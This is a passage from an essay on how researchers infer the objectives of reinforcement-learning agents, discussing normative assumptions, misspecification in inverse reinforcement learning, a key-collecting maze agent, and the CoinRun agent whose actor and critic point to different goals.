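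We reject it because of assumptions about what competent behaviour looks like, which Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions. The invented case relies on many of them. For example, the likelihood of 0.2 for a half-trained agent that fetches distant keys is an assumption about bad planners, and without some such assumption the likelihood of a policy given a reward is undefined. The researcher knows more than the observer in their proof, because she has the training reward, the earlier checkpoints and the agent's results in ordinary mazes. If the agent reaches chests in those mazes without trouble, she can reasonably expect it to plan equally well around keys. That is still an assumption, but it is much better founded than those we usually make about people.

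Experiments can partly show how much a wrong assumption matters. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, cite experiments in which a wrong model of how an agent acts on its reward led to large errors in the inferred reward, and the errors shrank as the model improved. They also point out that an inferred reward can be wrong and still be good enough for imitating an agent, but it has to be right if the goal is to learn what the agent pursues. A researcher who only wants to know whether the key collector will waste time in next week's mazes has a goal closer to imitation.

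### Is the objective more than a description?

In their forum post, jbkjr and Langosco explicitly apply the "intentional stance", which means predicting a system by treating it as if it had goals. They claim only in this sense that their key collector pursues keys and sometimes visits chests. The commenter adamShimi suggested a rival reading, in which the agent collects every key first and then opens the chests, and asked whether it does open them when it doesn't get stuck at the inventory display.

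A maze with one visible key sealed behind walls would help to decide between the two explanations. An agent that must have every key first should leave the chests closed, while one that visits chests now and then should open some. The display of collected keys accidentally creates a similar test, since the agent can't reach those keys either. The agent occasionally tries to collect them, which fits adamShimi's reading if it mistakes the pictures for real keys, but fits a key-seeking reflex equally well.

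Other replies were also cautious about the kind of claim they made. Rohin Shah wrote in his summary that the agent collects too many keys once they become common, which describes its behaviour without attributing a goal to it. Hilton wrote that the CoinRun agent was clearly "best described as" aiming for the end of the level rather than the coin. This is a strong claim about which description works best, but it can be true even if nothing inside the network represents the end of the level.

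Looking inside that agent made its objective less clear. Its network has two outputs, an actor that chooses actions and a critic that estimates future reward. Langosco and colleagues found that the critic's estimates were highest just before the end wall and, across 950 images, made no clear difference between those with and without the coin. When the wall was permeable, the actor went straight through it, away from the place the critic rated highest. The critic helps to train the actor but doesn't choose actions at test time. The objective "move right" fits the actor's behaviour but not the critic's estimates, which fit "be at the wall", so no single objective describes the whole network.

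The objection is right that a goal can be no more than a short description of a policy. An objective that only restates what the agent did is useless because every policy has one, as the pair with a reward for "whatever it does anyway" shows. In the invented case, "collect keys" is more useful because it predicted the walk to the distant keys before the researcher moved them. A habit of heading for any visible key would have predicted the same walk, and their predictions differ only where a direct response to the key fails, such as at a blocked route. If the two descriptions agreed in every maze she could build, either would predict the agent's behaviour equally well.
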